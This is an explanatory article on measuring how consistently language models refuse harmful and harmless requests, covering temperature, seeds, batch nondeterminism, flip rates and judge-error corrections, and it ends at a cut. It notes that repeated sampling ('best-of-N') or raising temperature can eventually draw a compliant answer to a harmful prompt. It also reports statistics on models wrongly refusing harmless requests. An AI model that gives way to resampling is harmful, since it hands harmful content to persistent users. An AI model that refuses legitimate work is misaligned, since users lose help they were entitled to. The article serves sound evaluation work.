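# Measuring How Consistently a Language Model Refuses: Flip Rates, Stability Indices and Sample Sizes

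## What it means for a refusal decision to be consistent

Refusal consistency is the extent to which a language model makes the same choice, to refuse or to comply, each time it receives the same request. Developers train chat models to decline requests that could help someone do harm, such as instructions for building a bomb, and to answer legitimate ones. Researchers check this training with benchmarks, which are fixed lists of requests (prompts), and commonly report the share of prompts the model refused. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, describes the usual practice as collecting a single response to each prompt. One response is not enough because, under ordinary settings, a model that refuses a request now may answer the identical request a minute later.

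### How a model produces a response

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next step. The finished response is one sample. Because the software normally picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, a second run from the same prompt can pick a different token at some point and produce a different response.

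Temperature controls how much randomness enters each pick. The model computes a raw score z for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the response has a 90% chance of starting with "Sorry" and a 10% chance of starting with "Sure", odds of nine to one. Doubling the temperature reduces the odds to their square root, three to one, so "Sure" now has a 25% chance. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to one, and the chance of "Sure" falls to about 1.2%. As T approaches zero, the more likely token's probability approaches 100%. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and users normally request it by setting the temperature to 0. The *sampling params* documentation for vLLM, a widely used program that runs language models, covers this convention.

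The seed is the number that initialises the random generator behind the picks. With the same seed and settings, the software should in principle reproduce a response exactly, and a new seed gives a fresh draw. In practice, however, Anthropic warns in its *Method* reference for the temperature parameter, which has a default of 1.0, that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0. Some users can't reduce the randomness at all, because Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if the user sets the temperature to anything but its default, according to Anthropic's release notes.

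### Why a model can both refuse and answer one prompt

Refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, identifies one dominant template, "I can't fulfill that request," among 141 bare refusals by Llama 3.1 8B. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) explain that a chat model without a reasoning stage cannot deliberate before it replies, because its first tokens are already part of the reply. The reply normally continues the way it began, as a refusal after "Sorry, I can't" or as an answer after "Sure, I can." If a request has a real chance of producing either opening, it therefore has a real chance of being either refused or answered.

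Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, so the split between refusing and complying can happen before the reply begins. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline, through four open models. For each prompt they generated five chains of thought and then five replies from each chain, all at a temperature of 0.6, and scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Scores varied much less among replies that shared a chain of thought than among replies that shared only the prompt, and for some prompts the chain determined the score almost entirely.

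One of those prompts asked how to commit identity theft. When the researchers made a small DeepSeek model begin its reasoning by saying that "someone is asking me how to commit" the crime, all 15 continuations ended in refusal. When it began by "trying to figure out how someone might" commit it, the average compliance score was 0.98. The two openings mean almost the same thing, and in normal use the model writes one or the other by chance. The researchers picked this prompt from a group with unusually variable outcomes, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often such splits occur.

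Higher temperatures make the less likely branch more likely. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, recorded which prompts each of seven open models refused under greedy decoding, then sampled those prompts ten times each at a temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the new responses were still coherent refusals, but for between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one response was coherent and didn't refuse. A temperature of 2.0 is extreme (Anthropic's scale stops at 1.0), so these figures show the effect at its high end.

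### The refusal probability of a prompt

For a given model under fixed conditions, a prompt's refusal probability, written p, is the long-run share of responses that are refusals. Each response is then like the toss of a weighted coin that lands on "refuse" with probability p and on "comply" with probability 1 − p. Separate requests share no memory, so it is reasonable to treat the responses as independent draws.

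A value of p applies only under fixed conditions. Changing the temperature changes the token probabilities, so a prompt probably has a different p at temperature 0.3 than at 1.0. A different system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request) may also change p. If greedy decoding worked perfectly, every run would produce the same text, so p would be exactly 0 or 1.

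An evaluator can't observe p directly and has to infer it from a handful of refusals and compliances. When p is 0.9, three samples will all be refusals 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), the same result as for a prompt the model always refuses. Some studies also use a third label for partial compliance. In those studies, p is still the probability of refusal, and full and partial compliance share the remaining probability.

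A prompt with p at 0 or 1 gets a perfectly consistent decision. At 0.5 the decision is as inconsistent as it can be.

### What the average refusal rate hides

Two imaginary models are tested on a benchmark of 100 harmful prompts. Model A always refuses 90 of the prompts and never refuses the other 10. Model B refuses each prompt with probability 0.9. Both models have an expected average refusal rate of 90%.

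| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal probability of each prompt | 1 for 90 prompts, 0 for 10 | 0.9 for all 100 |
| Average refusal rate | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that two samples of one prompt disagree | 0% | 18% |
| Prompts answered at least once in ten tries (expected) | 10 | 65 |

The 18% is the chance that the first sample is a refusal and the second is not (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) plus the chance of the reverse (also 0.09). The bottom row is based on the probability that Model B refuses a prompt ten times in a row, which is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

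Telling the two models apart requires sampling the same prompts repeatedly. Model A will score 90 on every run, while Model B's score will vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single run with one response per prompt could score 90 for either model.

For harmful requests, this difference determines how much a persistent user can get. Someone who keeps resubmitting prompts to Model A gets the same 10 answers however long they try, and the developer can list those 10 failures and work on them. With Model B, ten tries at each prompt yield an answer to about two thirds of the benchmark, and any prompt may eventually be answered. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work on "best-of-N" attacks, in which the success rate grew predictably with the number of attempts. They conclude that when a user draws many samples, the relevant risk is that at least one of them is not a refusal.

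Models also wrongly refuse harmless requests, often because the wording resembles something dangerous. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studies these false refusals by measuring compliance with harmful prompts and with harmless ones from the test sets XSTest-Safe and OKTest. In one set of its results, compliance ranged from 0 to 5% on the harmful prompts of AdvBench and from 71% to 83% on XSTest-Safe. These figures are also averages, so they don't show how refusals are distributed. A model that complies with 77% of harmless prompts may refuse 23% of topics for every user, or it may refuse any harmless prompt roughly one time in four, so that a user can get an answer by asking again. The first problem calls for work on particular topics. In the second, when two people ask the same legitimate question, one may get an answer and the other a refusal by chance.

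### Consistency, correctness and rewording

A consistent decision isn't necessarily a good one. A model that explains how to make a weapon every time anyone asks has p = 0 for that prompt and is perfectly consistent. A model that always refuses to explain how to kill a computer process is also perfectly consistent. Changing the first model so that it refuses half the time would make it safer but less consistent. Evaluations therefore need to report consistency figures alongside refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, not instead of them.

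A model that is consistent across samples may still be sensitive to rewording. The refusal probability applies to one exact string of text, so a model could refuse one phrasing every time and answer a paraphrase every time. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared several versions of harmless tasks and found that models tended to refuse more when the prompt left them free not to answer. Under that looser wording, Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of the time on a task about judging offensiveness, but the wording made almost no difference on a task about logical inference between sentences. An evaluator who combines paraphrases and repeated samples into a single number can't tell how much of the inconsistency comes from each.

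### The origin of the idea in educational testing

Researchers in educational testing faced the same problem half a century ago. In the early 1970s, schools were adopting tests that sorted students by whether they had mastered a skill, instead of ranking them. The standard measure of a test's reliability was the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions. In *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, presented in 1972, Hambleton and Novick explained why this measure was a poor fit for the new tests. Correlation depends on differences between students, and after a unit of teaching most students score about equally well. The correlation can then be close to zero even if every student would get the same verdict twice. The same difficulty arises with a model that refuses nearly all harmful prompts, because the prompts hardly differ in how often the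 model refuses them.

Hambleton and Novick suggested a simpler measure, the proportion of cases in which two equivalent tests would lead to the same decision. According to *The Internal and External Optimality of Decisions Based on Tests* (Mellenbergh and van der Linden, 1979), Swaminathan, Hambleton and Algina built on this idea in 1974 by defining the reliability of a pass/fail procedure as the agreement between decisions when the test is given repeatedly. They proposed measuring it with kappa, a coefficient that removes the agreement expected by chance.

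Later work gave the definition a statistical basis that carries over directly to refusals. In *Procedures for Computing Classification Consistency and Accuracy Indices with Multiple Categories*, Lee, Hanson and Brennan (2000) assume that a student has a fixed underlying level and that, given this level, the scores on two administrations of a test are independent draws from one distribution. The model set out above is the same, with a prompt in place of the student, a sample in place of the administration and the refusal probability in place of the underlying level. They calculate the chance that two verdicts match by adding up the squared probability of each category. For a prompt of Model B, this gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, the complement of the 18% disagreement.

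Repeating a test is much more practical with a language model than with students. Students remember, practise and forget, so a second sitting is never a clean repeat, and most testing programmes had to estimate consistency from a single sitting by using the many questions on the test. A single refusal or compliance has no such parts, but an evaluator can give a model the same request twenty times because it has no memory of earlier attempts.

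The testing literature also contains the main objection to relying on consistency. Mellenbergh and van der Linden argued that one can judge the quality of decisions only by comparing them with the true state of the people concerned, not by comparing two sets of decisions with each other. Current practice keeps both ideas under separate names. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define classification consistency as agreement across replications and classification accuracy as agreement with the category that a student's true score would earn. Even accuracy in this sense does not guarantee that a refusal decision is correct. The classical true score is an average over replications, so its nearest counterpart is the decision the model makes most often, which may be wrong for a harmful request.

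Lee and Harris add that no single definition of a replication is right for every case, and that the investigator chooses which conditions may vary based on how the result will be used. For language models, the conditions that could vary include the seed, the temperature and the wording of the request.

### The running example: Larsen's study

In the October 2026 revision of his study, Erik Larsen varied the seed and the temperature. He assembled 876 harmful prompts, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two standard collections of requests that a safe model should decline. He removed near-duplicates and used the plain requests, without the text that attackers append to break a model's safeguards. He ran every prompt on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model): Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

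Each model answered each prompt at four temperatures (0.0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five seeds at each, giving 20 combinations of temperature and seed, or sampling configurations. This produced 17,520 responses per model and 70,080 in all. Another language model, called the judge, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A prompt counted as flipped if its 20 responses did not all receive the same label.

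Between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. Each prompt got 20 responses, five at each of four temperature settings. Because p can change with temperature, a flip may come from chance within one setting or from a shift in p between settings. All the prompts were harmful, so these rates don't measure false refusals, and Larsen leaves open whether much larger models behave the same way.

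## Choosing what to vary and what to hold fixed

Larsen varied the seed and temperature across 20 responses to each prompt and kept the serving software the same. Another evaluator could fix the temperature and change only the seed, or fix both and change how busy the server is. All three designs produce a figure that could be called the model's consistency, but the figures can differ several-fold. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the figure is for before collecting responses.

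| What varies | What stays fixed | What the evaluator learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | Prompt, temperature, software, hardware | How often users of one deployed model get different decisions on the same request |
| Temperature, with several seeds at each | Prompt, software, hardware | How the refusal probability p changes with the setting |
| Batch size, hardware or serving software, usually at temperature 0 | Prompt, model, generation settings | Whether a decision depends on how the operator runs the model |

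### Seeds at one temperature

Changing only the seed gives repeated draws with the same refusal probability, p. To learn how a product behaves, an evaluator should use the product's own temperature, because the p its users face depends on it. Sometimes the developer fixes the temperature, as with the Claude models that reject any value but the default.

Consistency also depends on other generation settings, such as top-p (unrelated to the refusal probability p). Top-p limits the model to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value. Suppose a response opens with "Sorry" 95% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time. With top-p at 0.9, "Sorry" reaches the threshold alone, so the model always refuses a prompt it would otherwise have answered one time in twenty. Larsen set top-p to 1.0, which turns the cut-off off, so his results may overstate the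 inconsistency of a product that uses one.

Larsen used the same five seeds, 42 to 46, for every prompt. If the software restarts its random generator for each request, every prompt run with seed 42 gets the same sequence of random numbers. A sequence that favours unlikely openings may make unusual decisions more likely on many prompts at once, which makes the benchmark average less certain than it looks. Giving every request its own seed, and recording it, avoids this.

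### Sweeps of temperature, and the trouble with pooling

A temperature sweep suits a developer choosing a default temperature, or a company whose customers set their own. Both need a separate figure for each temperature. Larsen's headline flip rates pool responses across temperatures, which mixes random variation at each temperature with real changes in p between temperatures.

In an extreme case, a model always refuses a prompt at two low temperatures and always answers it at two high ones. The decision never changes at a fixed temperature, but half the pooled responses are refusals, as if the model had chosen at random each time.

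A milder case shows how the two parts add up. Suppose p is 1.00, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 at four temperatures, an average of 0.85. Two responses, each generated at a randomly chosen temperature, disagree with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 25.5%. Two responses at the same temperature disagree 0%, 9.5%, 32% or 45.5% of the time, which averages 21.75%. The missing 3.75 points come from the change in p, and they equal twice its variance across the temperatures:

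2p̄(1 − p̄) = average of 2pₜ(1 − pₜ) + 2 × variance of pₜ

Here p̄ is the average refusal probability and pₜ is the refusal probability at temperature t. Most of the pooled disagreement in this example is random, but the single figure of 25.5% is still a poor guide to what users see at either extreme. They see no disagreement at temperature 0 and 45.5% at the highest temperature.

Larsen reports that Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 5.1% across five seeds at temperature 0, 23.6% across five seeds at temperature 1.0, and 27.3% when responses from all temperatures were pooled. The pooled rate can't be lower than the highest single-temperature rate, because a prompt that flips at one temperature also flips in the pool. Pooling also gives each prompt more chances to flip, since it uses 20 responses per prompt instead of five.

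He also checked how often a single response from Llama matched the majority label. It did so 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 90.3% at 1.0 and 92.5% in the pool. Someone who relied on the pooled figure would expect mismatches 7.5% of the time, which is nearly six times the actual rate at temperature 0 (1.3%) but below the rate at 1.0 (9.7%).

Pooling results across temperatures makes sense when the mix of temperatures resembles actual use. If a company knows what share of its customers' requests use each temperature, it can weight the results by those shares and estimate how often two customers get different decisions. Equal weights on 0.0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 probably don't match any real group of users. An average is also the wrong figure for assessing deliberate misuse, because someone who controls the temperature can pick the one at which the model is most likely to comply.

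### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Repeated responses at temperature 0 often differ, even though they should be identical because the seed has no effect. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the cause to the way computers add numbers.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The lab added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

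A model's token scores come from very long sums of this kind, which small programs called kernels compute on a graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab argues that when a language model generates text, the order of addition doesn't depend on which of the GPU's cores finish first. Many people assume that it does, and that the order is therefore unpredictable. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

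The order of the additions depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. In a large batch, a kernel can give each core whole sums to add up alone. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and combines the partial totals, which changes the order of the additions and the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user can't see or control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which covers SGLang, another program for running language models, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

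A rounding difference changes the text only when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. It can then change which one the model picks, and because every later token depends on the text so far, the rest of the response may differ too. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

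In a chat model without a reasoning stage, a split that late would rarely change whether the response is a refusal, but a near tie between "Sorry" and "Sure" at the first token could.

### How often the text and the decision change

In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) measured how much hosted models' results vary when the settings are held fixed. In February 2025 they ran five models, all now old, on eight multiple-choice tasks, repeating each task ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of the same task.

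The wording varied much more than the answers. On a task about humorous edits of band and film names, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but its text wasn't identical across all ten runs for any question. On college mathematics, it chose the same answer every time for only half of the questions. Longer responses tended to vary more. Llama 3 8B gave deterministic results when the researchers ran it on their own GPU without the usual speed optimisations. This fits the batching explanation, although they could only speculate about what happened inside the hosted services.

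Larsen made a similar check on refusals, counting the prompts whose five responses at temperature 0 were identical down to the last character. All five matched for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. He processed prompts in batches of 32 with default settings. He thinks GPU arithmetic probably caused the differences between responses, but he did not test this. He couldn't run the check for the other two models.

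These figures show much more variation than those in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), where greedy outputs differed in about 1% to 7% of cases. When a judge counted equivalent wordings as the same, its outputs matched more than 99% of the time. Length may explain part of the gap, since Larsen allowed responses of up to 512 tokens and required all five to match.

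Most of the differences in text that Larsen found did not change the decision. His counts imply that Qwen 2.5 gave at least two different texts for 722 of the 876 prompts, but the decision flipped for no more than 72 of those (10%). For Llama, it flipped for about 44 of 233 (19%). Some of these flips may be errors by the judge. An evaluator who compares only the texts will greatly overestimate how often the decision changes.

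### Kadadekar's batching studies

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether batching alone can change a refusal. Its four studies all use greedy decoding and compare the labels a prompt receives under different serving conditions.

An initial study covered 31,410 rows from three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A row is one prompt run under two or more conditions, such as batch sizes of 1 and 32. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and questions that invite social bias. The capability prompts, which covered general knowledge, science and common misconceptions, served as a control because a general disturbance of the output should affect both groups about equally. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of rows and capability labels in 0.14%.

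Most of the apparent flips were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the automatic scorer had labelled differently. A single reviewer read 63 candidate rows and judged 17 to be real flips, which lowers the overall rate to about one row in 600 (0.16%). The correction also weakens the contrast between safety and capability, because multiple-choice answers leave less room for this kind of error.

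The contrast disappeared when Kadadekar extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed about as often as capability labels (a ratio of 0.94), and 159 flips went from compliance to refusal, while 81 went the other way. Safety flip rates varied widely across models, from 0 to 2.39%. Kadadekar detected no link between these rates and the type of safety training, though 15 models are too few to rule one out.

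The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often its text changed with the batch, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the label can't change unless the text does. As a simple first check, an evaluator can still compare texts at two batch sizes and investigate further only if they often differ.

Kadadekar also tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters, using five mixes at a batch size of 8. The study found no overall effect, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The study could detect only shifts of 4.7 percentage points or more, about twice the highest flip rate among the 15 models, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips in this study, 28 were in the unsafe direction.

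The most direct evidence on the cause comes from 55 rows that had appeared to flip in the initial study. Kadadekar reran them on an Nvidia H100 GPU with vLLM 0.19.1. The standard kernels produced 22 label flips, while batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, produced no flips and no changes in the text. The batch-dependent arithmetic therefore almost certainly caused the flips in these rows. Kadadekar chose rows that already looked unstable, so 22 in 55 is not an estimate of how often flips occur. Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models or temperatures above 0.

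Larsen's flip rates at temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0%, are far above Kadadekar's 0.16%, partly because Larsen used only harmful prompts, collected five responses to each, allowed three labels and did not remove judge errors. Kadadekar advises testing refusals on the same model, batch setting and kernels that the operator uses. The wide spread among the 15 models supports this advice.

### Turning the variation off

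Evaluators who run their own models can now remove most of this variation. With Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

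vLLM has since added a mode of its own, which users turn on by setting the variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1. One version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation limits it to recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs such as the H100 and B100. vLLM describes the feature as under active development and warns that it may reduce performance. The developers of SGLang have built a deterministic mode on the lab's work as well. People who use a hosted model can't turn on either mode themselves.

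Batch-invariant kernels are useful for finding out why labels differ. If the texts are identical and the labels still differ, the difference must come from the judge. These kernels are less suitable for predicting what users will see, because most products may run on standard kernels, in which case an evaluation should use those too.

### Why repeats at temperature 0 are not independent draws

At temperatures above 0, each response uses new random numbers, so 20 responses provide 20 separate pieces of evidence about p. At temperature 0, the software makes no random picks, so only conditions on the server can change the result, and requests sent close together tend to share those conditions.

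Suppose a model refuses a prompt when the batch contains up to 8 requests and answers it when the batch is larger. An evaluator who sends the prompt 20 times on a quiet night will get 20 refusals. These show only how the model behaves under light load, and users at a busy hour will all get an answer. If the 20 refusals were independent draws, they would be good evidence that the refusal probability p is above about 0.86.

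Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in similar groups. If n responses come in groups of m, and responses within a group have correlation r, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent responses. Twenty repeats in four sessions of five are therefore equivalent to about 6.7 independent repeats if the correlation is 0.5, and to four if it is 1.

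Sending more repeats in the same session therefore adds little. Larsen's five seeds at temperature 0 were five such repeats, since greedy decoding ignores the seed. It is better to vary the batch size or spread the requests over different times of day, and to report the results as variation across serving conditions.

### A procedure for collecting responses

1. Decide whose experience the figure should describe, and copy that deployment's temperature, top-p and system prompt. If several temperatures matter, collect a full set of responses at each and analyse them separately.

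2. Record the full stack. Larsen's list is a good model. It gives the versions of vLLM (0.6.3), PyTorch (2.4.1) and CUDA (12.1), the GPU (an A100 with 80 GB), the batch size, the sampling settings, the token limit, the absence of a system prompt and the template that formats each conversation.

3. Send every request as a new conversation with its own seed. If an earlier response is still in the conversation, the model can read it and may simply repeat its previous decision.

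4. Turn off any cache that stores finished responses, because it will return the same text again and make the model look perfectly consistent. Long responses that match exactly at a temperature of 1.0 are a warning sign. A prefix cache is less of a concern, since it stores only the processing of the prompt and the model still generates a new response. It can alter the rounding, however, so its setting belongs in the record.

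5. Keep the system prompt and the token limit the same for every response. A low limit can cut off a response after its opening caveats, before the model has given any harmful detail, and a reasoning model may run out of tokens before it replies at all. Changing the limit halfway through can therefore change the labels even if the model behaves exactly as before.

6. Shuffle the requests so that each prompt's repeats are spread over the whole run. If all 20 repeats of one prompt go out together, a temporary change on the server affects every one of them and looks like a property of the prompt.

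7. For a hosted model, log the exact model version and the date and time of every request, and use a dated version instead of a name that always points to the latest one. Providers can also change the system behind an unchanged name. According to zansara, who writes a newsletter on Substack, OpenAI promises only a best effort at reproducible output when a user sets a seed, and it returns a code called system_fingerprint that helps users notice such changes. If the version or the code changes during a run, the responses before and after it may come from different refusal probabilities, and the evaluator should analyse them separately.

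## Labelling each response as refusal or compliance

A study the size of Larsen's produces too many responses for people to read, so software usually labels them. Labelling mistakes matter more in a consistency study than in an ordinary benchmark. A refusal wrongly marked as compliance and a compliance wrongly marked as refusal cancel out in an average refusal rate, but in a consistency study each can look like a change of decision.

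### Keywords, classifiers, judges and people

Keyword matching labels a response a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The method takes very little computation and always gives identical texts the same label, but it can mislabel an answer as a refusal if the answer includes an apology or a disclaimer. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three researchers independently labelled a model's responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. They agreed on 401 responses, and keyword matching gave the same label for 90.0% of these.

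Keywords work better when the responses are formulaic. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) covers questions that have no valid answer. An audit of 4,500 outputs found only 4 false positives from its list of terms such as "undefined" and "no solution". The researchers have since replaced the list with a rubric that a language model helps to apply.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort responses. WildGuard, a widely used one, matched the human labels for 96.3% of the 401 XSTest responses on which the researchers agreed. When the 49 responses they disagreed on are included, its agreement with the majority label drops to 89.5%. In one disputed response, about killing bed bugs, the model said it couldn't give specific pest control advice and then offered general information. WildGuard labelled this a refusal. An evaluator who disagrees can't easily change the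 classifier's definition of refusal, because it comes from the training examples.

An evaluator who uses a language model as a judge writes the definition of refusal into the prompt. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of whether models help users get around unjust rules, had a judge sort responses into helping, deflecting and hard refusal. Two people also labelled 200 of the cases. They agreed with the judge (kappa of 0.89 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement) at least as closely as they agreed with each other (0.88). Judges can also label finer distinctions, such as the reason a model gives for refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* gave a GPT-5.5 judge 25 worked examples of that task and found moderate to high agreement with human labels on 100 other responses.

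Hedged answers cause many of the errors. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) studied abstention, a behaviour closely related to refusal in which a model declines to answer because it lacks information. The paper's automatic detector disagreed with the human majority on 16 of 100 responses. In 13 of the 16, the detector labelled the response an abstention but most human readers considered it an answer, usually because the model had hedged at length before answering.

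All these comparisons use human labels as the reference, but those labels are imperfect. Any two of the three XSTest researchers agreed on between 89.7% and 95.3% of responses, so no automatic method could have matched all three on every response.

Agreement between judges also depends on the question they are asked. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges several yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was a refusal and whether it was safe. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. For English responses to 56 requests involving violence, crime and similar harms, alpha was 0.90 on refusal and 0.60 on safety. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, alpha on safety was about zero, although the judges' labels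 matched 74% of the time. Most judges called nearly everything safe, which produces many matches by chance. An evaluator measuring refusal should therefore ask the judge whether the model refused, not whether the response was safe.

### Two labels or three

Larsen counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or redirected the user towards safety, as partial compliance if it gave limited information with caveats or warnings, and as compliance if it answered directly. Many benchmarks use only two labels, so the evaluator has to decide whether partial answers count as refusal or compliance.

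How partial answers are labelled can reverse the result for a prompt. In Larsen's study, one request for harmful instructions received 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. With three labels, the most common label is partial compliance. With two, the model complied 17 times out of 20 if partial answers count as compliance, but refused 12 times out of 20 if they count as refusals.

Larsen tested how the labelling of partial answers affects the flip rate, averaged over his four models. The rate was 24.9% when partial answers had their own label, 17.8% when they counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Merging two labels removes only the flips between them, so these figures also show that flips between partial answers and refusals were more common than flips between partial answers and compliance.

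| Labels among a prompt's 20 responses | Three labels | Partial counts as compliance | Partial counts as refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal and partial compliance only | 13.5% | 13.5% | no flip |
| Partial and full compliance only | 7.1% | no flip | 7.1% |
| Both refusal and full compliance | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Flip rate | 24.9% | 17.8% | 11.4% |

Only 4.3% of prompts received both an outright refusal and a full answer. More than half of the flips were between refusal and partial compliance, where human readers also tend to disagree. The headline figure of 24.9% is correct under Larsen's definition, but a reader who takes "flip" to mean a change from refusal to a full answer would overestimate the problem almost sixfold.

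How to label a partial answer depends on the harm it could do. A partial recipe for a nerve agent may give an attacker the missing step, so it should count as compliance. General remarks about how burglars choose houses would help a burglar little, so it may be reasonable to count them as refusals. For harmless requests, the label depends on whether the user got what they asked for. It is safest to label responses as refusals, partial answers or compliance, and to publish the flip rate twice, once with partial answers counted as refusals and once with them counted as compliance. If partial answers aren't labelled separately at the start, separating them later means judging every response again.

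### How judge errors create false flips

Suppose a model refuses a prompt every time, and the judge independently mislabels 1% of responses. The judge labels all five of five responses correctly with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the prompt appears to flip with probability 4.9%. With 20 responses, that probability rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, and a benchmark of 876 such prompts would falsely show about 160 as flipping. Drawing more samples makes the problem worse because each one is another chance for a labelling error.

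By coincidence, these probabilities almost match the results for Gemma 3 12B, the most stable model in Larsen's study, which flipped on 4.9% of prompts across five responses at temperature 0 and on 18.4% across all 20. A constant rate of judge error can't explain all the flips, since Gemma's flip rate across five responses rose to 12.6% at temperature 1.0. But the flip rate at temperature 0 alone doesn't show whether the model or the judge was inconsistent.

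Stock refusals are easy to label, so a judge's errors tend to collect on prompts that produce hedged answers. This changes how many prompts falsely flip. If a judge mislabels 1% of responses and its errors are spread evenly across prompts, 18% of prompts would falsely flip in 20 samples. If the same errors all fall on a tenth of the prompts, with a 10% error rate on each, only 8.8% would. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to predict the number of false flips.

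### Correcting for judge error

Pairwise disagreement, the probability that two sampled responses to the same prompt receive different labels, is easier to correct than the flip rate. Let d be the true disagreement and e the probability that the judge mislabels a response. Assume there are two labels, e is the same for refusals and compliances, and errors are independent.

If the two true decisions differ, the labels also differ when the judge gets both right or both wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e², or 1 − 2e(1 − e). If the true decisions match, the labels differ only when the judge gets exactly one wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Weighting the two cases by d and 1 − d gives:

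observed disagreement = d(1 − 2e)² + 2e(1 − e)

Solving for d gives the correction:

d = (observed disagreement − 2e(1 − e)) / (1 − 2e)²

If the observed disagreement is 5% and e is 1%, d is (0.05 − 0.0198) / 0.9604, or about 3.1%. Judge errors therefore account for more than a third of the observed disagreement. The formula also works for disagreement averaged over many prompts, as long as e is about the same for all of them.

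The estimate of d is sensitive to e. With the same observed 5%, d would be 4.1% if e were 0.5%, and 1.2% if e were 2%. If e were 3%, the formula would give a negative d, so either the estimate of e is too high or an assumption is wrong.

Equal error rates are often a poor assumption. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested how well judges spot responses that conflict with human rights. Most judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, by as much as twenty to one for a judge called Fanar, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's safety filter also blocked it from judging some responses, mostly ones that violated human rights. A refusal study could lose labels in the same way, mainly for responses in which the model complied.

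If the judge labels a share a of refusals as compliance and a share b of compliances as refusals, the formula becomes:

observed disagreement = d(1 − a − b)² + 2a(1 − a)p̄ + 2b(1 − b)(1 − p̄)

Here p̄ is the true refusal rate averaged over prompts. It equals (q̄ − b) / (1 − a − b), where q̄ is the refusal rate according to the judge. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time, and the judge labels every refusal correctly but mislabels one in five compliances as a refusal. The judge is then wrong on 2% of responses. If the observed disagreement is 5%, the simple formula with e at 2% gives a true disagreement of 1.2%, and the fuller formula gives 2.8%. With three labels, the evaluator needs an error rate for every pair of true and assigned labels.

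### Errors that repeat

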